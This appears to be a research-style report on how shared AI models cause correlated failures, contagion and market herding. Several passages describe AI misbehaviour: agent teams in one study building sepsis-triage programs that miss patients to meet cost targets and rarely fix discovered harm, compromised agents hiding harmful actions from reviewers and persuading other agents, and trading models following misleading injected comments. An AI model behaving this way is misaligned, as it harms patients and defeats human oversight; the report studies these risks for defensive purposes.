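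If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no patient with it, and every model trained on that sample may then miss the condition. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, whatever the learning method, reducing the chance of a shared failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). This amount grows slowly as γ shrinks, but training more models on the same records cannot replace the additional data.

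When randomness in training causes the errors, the outlook is better. A learning method is replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, it usually produces the same model from different samples of the same population. This sounds like a recipe for uniformity, but it means that errors depend mainly on the random choices, and a developer can vary those at will. Let ρ be the probability that two samples lead to different models. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the developer's sample is good enough that k training runs with new random choices all misjudge the person with probability at most

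(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

When q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the chance that all three runs fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples. But replicable methods need so much data that Cohen and colleagues recommend training on separate samples unless a developer wants replicability for its own sake.

Dividing a fixed dataset between two models can also help. Each model may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data, but in some cases both fail on the same person less often than the single model fails. Two deployers that each used a different one of these models would then shut out fewer people than if they shared the more accurate one.

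Training on separate data does less to prevent shared mistakes when tools are built on the same foundation model. Suppose a foundation model is equally likely to be sound or flawed for some group of patients. Tools built on a sound model never misjudge these patients, and tools built on a flawed one misjudge them 20% of the time. Three hospitals each fine-tune a tool independently, using only their own records. If each starts from a different foundation model, with its own independent chance of being flawed, all three tools misjudge a patient in that group 0.1% of the time. If all three start from the same foundation model, this happens 0.4% of the time, even though each tool is as accurate as before.

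## How a shared or spreading fault makes the worst loss larger

When failures coincide, the worst year becomes far worse even if the average year stays the same. Models from different companies already tend to err on the same cases, but deployers can also fail together more directly, through a common shock or contagion. A common shock hits every user of a shared component at once, leaving no time to disconnect. In contagion, a fault spreads step by step from one system to others that depend on its output, so someone may be able to interrupt it.

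### One fault that hits every deployer

If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is 10 a year, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the actual number will be between 4 and 17 in about 98% of years. If instead the only cause of failure is a component that all the deployers share, and it has a 1% chance of failing each year, then on average there will be no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 failures in the remaining year.

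Past records would usually make the shared arrangement look safer. Over ten years, the shared component has a 90% chance of never failing, while 1,000 independent deployers would have about 100 failures between them.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, is much larger when failures share a cause. In the worst 1% of years, an average of 19 of the 1,000 deployers fail if the failures are independent, whereas all 1,000 fail if the cause is shared.

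Most deployers face both kinds of fault. Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers has a 0.5% chance per year of failing from a shared fault and a 0.5% chance of failing from its own. The expected number of failures is still about 10. The shared fault occurs in 0.5% of years, which is half of the worst 1%, and in those years all 1,000 deployers fail. In the other half of the worst 1%, about 13 fail. The expected shortfall is the average of 1,000 and 13, or about 506.

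The table gives the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years as a share of all deployers.

| Number of deployers | All failures separate | Half the risk shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 51.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 50.6% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 50.3% | 100% |

Adding deployers evens out losses from separate failures but not from a shared one. An insurer of 100,000 deployers with separate failures could prepare for the worst 1% of years by holding slightly more than it pays out in an average year. If half the risk were shared, it would need to hold about 50 times the average year's payout.

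These figures depend on the percentage of years counted as the worst. With half the risk shared among 1,000 deployers, the expected shortfall in the worst 5% of years is only about 11% of deployers, because the shared fault occurs in a tenth of those years. The calculation also counts 1,000 failures as 100 times as bad as ten. That probably understates the harm of widespread failure in a service like emergency care, where a hospital in trouble relies on its neighbours.

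### A fault that passes from system to system

A triage tool's output might go to four other programs, which assign beds, order tests, call in staff and alert the ambulance service. Suppose every system in a network feeds four others, and each of the four takes on its faults with probability t. A faulty system then passes the fault to 4t others on average, a number called the branching ratio.

At t = 0.2 the branching ratio is 0.8. The first faulty system leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the first system, is

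1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

Most faults do less damage than this average suggests. In 41% of cases the fault never leaves the first system.

At t = 0.3 the branching ratio is 1.2, so each round of spreading is larger on average than the one before, and the sum has no limit. The fault may still die out early by luck. To find the chance that it doesn't, suppose the number of systems that take on the fault from each faulty system follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, with an average of 1.2. Let s be the chance that a fault spreads without limit. It does so only if at least one of the systems it reaches goes on to spread it without limit, which gives

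s = 1 − e^(−1.2s)

The solution is about 31%. If each system feeds exactly four others, the chance is about 40%.

Real networks are finite, so the spread stops when the fault runs short of new systems to reach. In a large random network, the equation also gives the share of systems that a major outbreak reaches, which is also 31%. With 1,000 systems, a fault therefore has roughly a 31% chance of reaching about 310 of them. Raising t from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average number of systems a fault reaches from five to about 100, including faults that die out.

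An update could cause that rise while making the model more accurate. Suppose all 1,000 systems run on the same model. The old version's mistakes often broke the expected layout, so the receiving systems rejected 80% of its faulty outputs. The new version makes half as many mistakes, but its layout is always correct, so the receiving systems reject only 70%. If the old version started 100 faults a year, they reached systems about 500 times in total. The new version starts 50 faults a year, which reach systems about 5,000 times. A deployer that tested the new version by itself would find that it makes fewer mistakes, but not that its faults spread further.

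Extra connections can have the same effect. If each system fed six others instead of four, the branching ratio would reach 1.2 with t still at 0.2.

### Why agents in a team check less

The probability t depends on how well the receiving system checks its inputs. Agents can run tests and question a result, so a network of agents might stop more faults than a chain of simple programs. Much of the work on this subject relies on imagined cases. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies risks by working through scenarios about a smart electricity grid and a welfare system.

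*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one managing the project and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these data, so the test showed how far the single agent and the team would each sacrifice patients' safety to save money.

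Teams sacrificed more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The test data included 28 sepsis patients, so the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

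Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each coder tended to work only on its own part. Teams using Mythos Preview ran the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, and less often discovered that the program would harm patients. When teams did discover the problem, they were less likely than single agents to try to fix it.

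Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. Testing accounts for about a quarter of the gap and attempted fixes for more than half, though these shares depend on the order in which the analysis adds the behaviours.

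The 84% may be too high. Another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and it had access to each program's results. It had to support every finding with a quotation, but the results could still have influenced which evidence it chose.

The pattern was less clear on a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams again checked less, but this consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. So a deployer can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will do so on another.

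Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program's safety and free to change any part of it. Appointing a safety lead led to more testing and fixing. The specification did not, and probably made each coder's decisions more cautious instead.

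The study suggests that dividing work among more agents could raise t if no agent is responsible for checking the work as a whole. It does not measure how faults pass between separate organisations, because all the models came from Anthropic and the agents worked together on one project.

### A loss that more agents cannot average away

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board analyse common shocks and contagion together in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). The monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

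They begin with a single agent and adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. For an agent, the formula becomes

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of at least one failure grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. Severity depends on how large the damage is and how likely someone is to detect it in time and repair it. Reach is how many records, accounts or systems the agent can affect, including through permissions it does not normally use.

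Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the expected loss if the factors rise together. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from reviewers and exploit unused permissions, all at once. In one of the monograph's simulations, attacks affected 3% of sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

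For a large number of agents on the same foundation model, Nagaraj and Lee prove that the expected shortfall per agent has a floor. Let a common shock have probability c and cost each agent an average of M, and let separate failures cost each agent an average of m. In the worst fraction w of outcomes, the average loss per agent approaches

loss floor = M × (c/w) + m

This holds if c is no greater than w. In the earlier example with half the risk shared, c and m are both 0.005, w is 0.01, and M is 1 if a failure counts as one unit of loss. The floor is then 0.505, or 50.5% of deployers. That is slightly higher than the 50.3% in the table because the formula counts a deployer twice if it fails for both reasons.

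A larger group can still reduce the risk of large losses per agent when the agents share a model. In another simulation, a single agent had a 1% chance of losing more than $2,245. A group of 256 agents had the same chance of losing more than $153 per agent if they were independent, and more than $782 per agent if they shared a model. The larger group averaged out some of the risk in both cases, but not the part the agents shared.

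The monograph's contagion threshold is the branching ratio of 1 described above. The monograph also shows that, at a branching ratio of 2, a major outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided network. If the network is divided into 16 isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5%, but an attacker who can start one in every segment still reaches 80%.

A compromised agent can also spread a fault by persuasion, asking another agent to do something harmful and giving a plausible reason. Suppose technical connections alone have a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion alone has one of 0.4. A fault spreading by either route alone would die out, but together the routes have a branching ratio of 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the agents. An operator who had checked only the technical connections would wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

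Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent which gives in to persuasion can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the larger ratio, 0.8, determines the spread, and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think the first assumption is usually right where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may itself consist of writing something that other agents read.

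Using different models may not remove the shared risk if agents copy one another more in a crisis. In the monograph's example, no two agents share a model, but each gives the others' behaviour a weight of 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in bad ones. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is then about 70% higher than the overall average, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it.

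### Can only prevention limit irreversible harm?

A hospital can't take back a dose of medicine the way it can correct a wrong entry in a patient's record. The monograph argues that when harm is irreversible, only prevention can reduce the minimum loss, not monitoring or repair. Prevention here means changing the system in advance so that the agent can't take the harmful action, or so that fewer agents share the same exposure.

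In the single-agent case, an irreversible action costs at least $50,000 and has about a 0.59% chance of occurring in a session. If the sessions where it occurs all fall within the worst 1%, they make up about 59% of that group, so the group's average loss is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or nearly $30,000. If the operator will accept an average of no more than $2,500, it has to remove the agent's ability to perform the action, because noticing the action afterwards doesn't make it less likely and nobody can reverse it.

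The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and much of the conclusion that review can't help follows from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and note that the minimum loss shrinks in proportion to the share of such actions that review blocks. In their simulation, the actions often cost much more than $50,000, and the average loss from them in the worst 1% of sessions is about $148,000. Review would have to block more than 98% of the actions to reduce that average to $2,500. That would be difficult, but possible in some settings, especially where such actions are few and a person has time to examine each one.

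Review matters more in the monograph's earlier simulation. Reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and with enough reviewers the chance of a catastrophe falls below the permitted limit of one in 1,000 sessions. But it never falls below about 0.66 in 1,000, so a service with a million sessions a year would still have about 660 catastrophes. The better argument for prevention is therefore the volume of use, because even a small rate of missed actions can cause many disasters over many sessions.

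Some of the disagreement is about words. In a clinical example, Nagaraj and Lee classify mandatory human approval of high-risk decisions as prevention, because the agent cannot complete the action alone, while many hospitals would call it review. The important distinction is whether the check comes before or after the action. A check beforehand still depends on the person making it, and it prevents very little if a nurse approves nearly every suggestion.

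Under the monograph's formula for many agents, an operator can lower the irreversible floor either by removing the dangerous action or by reducing the share of agents that a common shock can reach. In the numerical example, the floor falls from 0.304 to 0.157 if the shock can reach only half the agents, on a scale where 1 is the loss if every agent takes the action.

A provider can reduce that share by releasing an update to a few customers first, but this protects the remaining customers only if someone notices the fault before the next stage of the release. Detection can therefore lower the floor for the whole group even when it comes too late to protect the first patients or payments. Monitoring is useless against irreversible harm when a shock reaches every agent at once, but it can help when the shock arrives in stages.

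Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from incidents. Their simulations confirm the algebra but don't test whether real agents behave this way. They also point out that the most important number, the probability of a shock that hits every agent, is the hardest to estimate, because the records may contain only one such event or none.

### CrowdStrike, LiteLLM and the outages of November 2026

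The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was a common shock, though not an AI failure. The security company distributed a faulty update to its software that protects Windows computers. Computers that installed the update crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at about the same time. Each computer received the fault directly from CrowdStrike, not from another computer.

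CrowdStrike soon withdrew the faulty update, but many crashed computers could not download the repair, and staff had to fix them by hand. A provider that hosts a foundation model can recover more easily by restoring the old version on its own machines, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The CrowdStrike failure is evidence of how far one faulty update can reach, but not of how often foundation models fail.

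Faults can spread through the software that surrounds AI models, as happened with LiteLLM, a widely used program that lets developers send requests to hundreds of language models. In March 2026, an attack on Trivy, a tool LiteLLM's developers used for security scanning, exposed one of their access tokens. Two new LiteLLM releases then appeared with hidden code that stole passwords, keys and files. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who ran them to assume that every credential the program could access was stolen. Stolen credentials can open other systems, so the attack could spread beyond LiteLLM's users.

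The accounts disagree on how long the compromised releases were available. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March, before the package site PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload.

A deployer's exposure depended on how it installed LiteLLM. The official ready-made installation specifies exact versions of the software it needs, so customers who used it were not affected, and for them t was effectively zero. Deployers whose systems automatically fetched the newest release during those minutes or hours had no such protection.

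According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the two releases by 16:00. This stopped new installations from PyPI but could not undo the thefts. Owners could still replace the stolen credentials before anyone used them. A model that classifies harm only as reversible or irreversible omits the possibility of limiting the damage after an irreversible event.

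Failures can also cluster without a common fault. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency within about a week. The FAA ordered the longest nationwide halt to flights since September 2001. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

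*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the organisations gave different explanations. Chase blamed a bug in its own software, and the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity.

Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If outages are independent and average five every 30 days, about 11% of calendar weeks, or roughly six a year, will have three or more.

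Contagion did occur inside Microsoft, where servers became overloaded as they tried to recover. For example, if ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and one fails, the other nine can take over its work by running at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so more of them fail and the load on the rest keeps rising. In the contagion model above, t stays constant, but here it jumps from almost zero to almost one after the second failure.

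AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the November outages. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to patch their software before attackers can exploit the flaws, and hurried patches can cause new faults. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and some engineers she interviewed doubted that AI was to blame at all.

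A rush to patch raises the risk for many organisations without making them fail together. If 1,000 organisations each install ten patches a month instead of five, and each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the expected number of outages rises from five to ten a month. If the faults are independent, the outages would still be scattered across different organisations and days. A common shock would occur if all 1,000 organisations installed the same faulty patch.

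## How similar AI decisions can reinforce one another in financial markets

Financial firms can deepen one another's losses even when all their models work as intended. When a fund sells shares to limit its losses, it pushes the price down a little, which gives other funds a reason to sell too. Each sale may be sensible by itself, but together they cause much of the fall the funds were trying to avoid.

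### Ten funds and a 2% fall

Suppose ten funds hold the same company's shares, and each fund's model recommends selling once the price has fallen by a set percentage. Each fund that sells lowers the price by a further 0.3% of its starting value. If bad news cuts the price by 2% and all ten models are set to recommend selling at 2%, all ten funds sell and the total fall reaches 5%.

If the triggers range evenly from 1% to 10%, only the funds with triggers at 1% and 2% sell. The fall stops at 2.6% because the next trigger is at 3%.

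A fund that tested its model alone would find that its sale deepens the fall from 2% to 2.3%, which may seem acceptable if selling limits its losses. The test would not include the other nine funds' sales. A fund that knew about the shared trigger would have a reason to set its own trigger at a slightly smaller fall, so that it could sell before the rest. If all ten did this, a smaller fall would start the selling.

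Compared with varied triggers, a shared trigger makes medium-sized falls much worse, but it keeps small falls from growing and makes no difference to large ones. If the news lowers the price by 1.9%, funds that share a 2% trigger do not sell. With varied triggers, one fund sells, its sale sets off a second, and the total fall reaches 2.5%. If the news lowers the price by 8%, all ten funds sell either way and the total fall reaches 11%.

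The protection from varied triggers also depends on how easily the market absorbs sales. When the triggers are one point apart and each sale lowers the price by 0.3 points, a sale sets off about 0.3 further sales on average (a branching ratio of about 0.3). In a thinner market, where each sale lowered the price by a full point, the ratio would be 1. The 2% fall would then set off all ten sales in turn and end at 12%, the same as with a shared trigger. Buyers often withdraw in a crisis, so varied triggers may protect a market least at those times.

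Trading programs produced sudden joint selling long before language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value (Ross, So and colleagues, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). Newer AI could lead more firms to sell in response to the same triggers. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), this might happen if firms use the same few models, train on the same data, or separately arrive at very similar designs. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on AI trading agents, describes simultaneous sales by similar models as plausible rather than observed.

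### What central banks know about actual use

Central banks have good evidence that financial firms use AI, but much less evidence of how far it controls trading. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) warned of herding, a term regulators often use for any tendency of firms to act alike. At the time, the ECB described AI adoption by European financial companies as "in the early stages", according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024).

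Adoption has since spread widely. ECB president Christine Lagarde gave newer figures in her 1 October speech, *Where AI risks meet* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks, broadly the large ones that the ECB supervises directly, now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But only 5% of asset managers surveyed this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

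On 18 November, the ECB published a fuller study, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. It concludes that shared providers can expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) lists credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management among those tasks. However, much of the study's adoption data covers the wider economy. For example, it reports that automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai in January 2025 to 39% that August, which has no direct bearing on trading.

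| Year | Group | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UK financial firms | 72% used AI to improve internal processes or planned to | Bank of England |
| 2024 | UK financial firms | About half only partly understood the AI they used | Bank of England |
| 2025 | EU enterprises of all kinds | About 20% used at least one AI technology, up 6.5 points in a year | EconoTimes |
| 2026 | Significant euro area banks | Nearly nine in ten used generative AI | The Brussels Times |
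| 2026 | Asset managers | 5% gave AI some autonomous authority over recommendations or trades | The Brussels Times |

These surveys asked different groups different questions, and the ECB study warns against comparing such results directly. A bank counts towards the "nine in ten" even if it uses a chatbot only to summarise documents. The 5% is more relevant to herding, but it is a share of firms, which could manage a small or large part of the money. The figure also combines trades with recommendations, which a person can still reject.

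Sharing a provider has already caused one joint disruption. In June 2026, a provider suspended access to two advanced models because of a US export-control directive covering them, and Europe abruptly lost both. Access to one returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Lagarde cited this as a risk of relying on a few foreign models. The disruption affected the shared supply of models, and the account of her speech does not link it to firms selling assets at the same time.

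The Bank of England's 2025 analysis reported that algorithmic trading firms already used established AI techniques such as decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, but that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widely deployed. Its more alarming passages describe scenarios that might arise later. In one, many firms hold similar positions with borrowed money and have to sell them at the same time. In another, trading models learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make such periods more likely.

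The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability updated this assessment on 1 April 2026 in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden wrote that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted advanced AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk", but expected the risk to rise, potentially rapidly, as firms' plans for AI grew. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, and the Bank and its foreign counterparts are developing simulations to find out when trading agents might herd.

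The April judgement is now eight months old. By October, Lagarde described agents that had begun to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, although most uses still involved limited autonomy. The Bank planned a new survey of AI use for 2026, which should show more clearly how quickly this is changing.

*Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compared assessments by five institutions, including the IMF, the ECB and the Bank of England, and found herding among the risks they mentioned most often. The number of institutions that mention herding doesn't show how likely it is, and these institutions cite one another. For instance, the Bank of England's analysis supports its concern partly with an IMF exercise in which people in the industry named herding and market concentration as the top risk. Both the analysis and the exercise record informed opinion, and neither measures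 AI models trading together.

In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had a different priority, which was cyber risk. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 31 August, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI models. Cyber risk was the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or technology they share, at the same time. He also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

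A cyberattack on shared technology is a common shock that can occur without AI systems making similar trading decisions. AI companies' share prices could also fall without such decisions, for example if human investors lose confidence in the companies' profits.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Most experiments on herding use a narrower definition, in which traders herd only if they follow other people's trades instead of their own information. Herding in this sense can be rational. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, and its price stays at 50. Traders act one after another, each with a private tip that is right 70% of the time. An undecided trader follows their own tip.

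If the first two traders buy, the third can infer that both had good tips. Even if the third trader's own tip is bad, they should buy, because two good tips and one bad one make it 70% likely that the share is worth 100. Every later trader faces the same choice, so everyone buys and their purchases no longer reveal anything about their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade. If the share is in fact worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips are both wrong and the cascade starts immediately.

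In most markets, purchases raise the price. If the price fully reflects what earlier trades revealed, a trader gains nothing by copying those trades and does better to rely on their own private information, but people often fail to do this.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do better than financial professionals by repeating a 2009 experiment in which professionals traded using private signals. The models received instructions similar to the originals, along with the current price and trading history, and stated what they would do after each possible signal. They followed their private signals 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals', according to a monograph by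 Nagaraj and Lee, which shares an author with the 2025 study.

The result changed when the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit. The models could then be led to follow the crowd in versions of the game where doing so is profitable because the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades. Trading firms want profit, so these instructions may be closer to real use than the original ones. Hansen and Lee argue that such herding improves market discipline but could still affect financial stability. Nagaraj and Lee add that rational and irrational herding have the same effect on the worst losses, since both make agents lose money together.

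The experiment's main limitation is that it gave each trader separate information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of conference comments on the work, Liu points out that almost everything an AI model can read is public. This makes it unclear what would count as a model's private signal. Ten models that read the same news may all sell without reacting to one another, just as the ten funds did. A low rate of herding in the experiment therefore does not rule out a high rate of simultaneous selling.

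Liu also questions the comparison with people, because the human results date from before 2009 and professionals may behave differently now. The models may have avoided herding because experts taught them to during training, in which case other models might herd. People and AI also traded separately in the experiment, whereas they trade together in a live market.

AI agents can also readily follow a crowd when they have nothing else to go on. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues that measured how strongly the most popular choice in a group attracted each agent. Groups of agents running on Llama 3 70B could reach agreement up to an estimated size of about 30, and those on GPT-4o up to about 80. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest the researchers tried. Llama 3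 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that mostly ignored the crowd in Hansen and Lee's experiment, probably because that market game gave them evidence of their own. De Marzo and colleagues' agents were not trading, so the result is only suggestive for markets, but it may matter in a crisis, when private evidence tends to be scarce.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. Economists have long had statistical measures of investor herding, but no study in the survey applies them to AI agents trading in a live market.

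### When every trader reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues studied similarity rather than imitation. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each model chose to buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the share's price and its underlying value, leaving the model's response to everything else, such as recent price trends and analysts' views.

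If these remaining responses are correlated, part of them remains however many models trade, like the loss from a shared fault. The variance of the average response, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, is

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. The researchers estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With ten models the variance would therefore be about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent.

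More capable models responded more alike. Capability explained roughly half the differences in correlation between pairs of models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that buying from several providers does not address the main cause of the similarity. Their sample of seven models gives this conclusion limited support, because only about three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. The evidence on capability is also weaker than 21 separate comparisons would be, because each model belongs to six pairs. Less capable models may also seem less alike partly because their answers are more erratic.

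The researchers then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model that saw an estimate of the true value. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The similarity between copies helped in this case because they all corrected the price in the right direction.

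In another version, every trader received eight comments each round saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who believed the comments would put the value below 100 and sell. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% for all three models with neutral comments to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

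This is good evidence that shared false information can turn accurate traders into a source of error, but weaker evidence that more capable models make markets riskier. The market simulation compared only three models and never mixed them. The misleading comments also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured whether the models obeyed it. In a live market, some traders would have other sources and could profit by buying from those who had been misled. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation by other traders and changes in how easily people can buy and sell could strengthen or weaken the effect.

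Other studies also find that using more models adds little independence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market experiment in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If the models were equally accurate, the average correlation between their errors was nearly 0.7. Simulated markets with language-model traders have also produced bubbles. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread from agent to agent and pushed prices up until the higher prices seemed to confirm those beliefs. But a simulation can reproduce familiar patterns without showing how often they would occur in real markets, where firms set the limits and real money is at stake.

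### Would similar models speed up a crisis or calm it?

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in 2024 that markets where autonomous AI does much of the trading might absorb information more efficiently but be less resilient to shocks. But Hansen and Lee's results suggest that wider use of AI advisers could mean fewer bubbles, if the advisers rely on evidence when people would panic or get carried away.

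The Bank gives other reasons for optimism. Better use of data could leave fewer firms with so much debt that a fall in prices forces them to sell. AI could also help investment managers tailor portfolios to individual clients, which would make those portfolios less alike.

The two views partly concern different causes of selling. Calm analysis can prevent sales driven by fear or imitation, but not sales that a lender or a risk limit requires. Suppose better risk management allows all ten funds in the earlier example to wait for a 6% fall before selling. News that lowers the price by 2% then causes no sales, so the funds do better than with triggers ranging from 1% to 10%. News that lowers it by 6% still makes all ten sell, and the price falls 9% in total, compared with 8.4% with the varied triggers. Similar models could therefore make crises rarer but slightly worse. Which effect matters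 more depends on how often large shocks occur.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could steady markets through "cognitive guardrails", instructions in trading agents' prompts that correct known biases. This would be easier than retraining thousands of human traders. However, a mistake in an instruction given to every agent would affect them all at once.

If ten analysts recommend selling a share, an investor may also treat this as ten pieces of evidence when all ten consulted the same model. *AI information cascades*, a theoretical paper, shows that a shared model can speed up herding but can also discourage it, because investors who suspect a shared source have reason to discount the analysts' agreement and give more weight to their own information. They would need to know how many of the analysts had used the same model to discount it by the right amount, and firms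 seldom disclose this.

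## Slow dependence on many models compared with one highly capable system

Dependence on AI models builds up over years, while a bad update or a wave of selling does its damage within hours or weeks. The dependence may do no visible harm until a service has to run without the models.

In the triage example, dependence could form without anyone deciding on it. The hospital introduces the tool as a second opinion. The tool is usually right, so nurses begin from its suggestion and get less practice at judging urgency themselves. Later the hospital stops teaching the old procedure to new staff and cuts the shifts that the tool has made unnecessary. If 15% of the nurses leave each year and their replacements learn only with the tool, then after five years about 44% of the nurses will have ever sorted patients without it, and none will have done so recently. The hospital would have to hire and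 retrain staff to stop using the tool, so it keeps the tool even if the price rises or the answers get worse.

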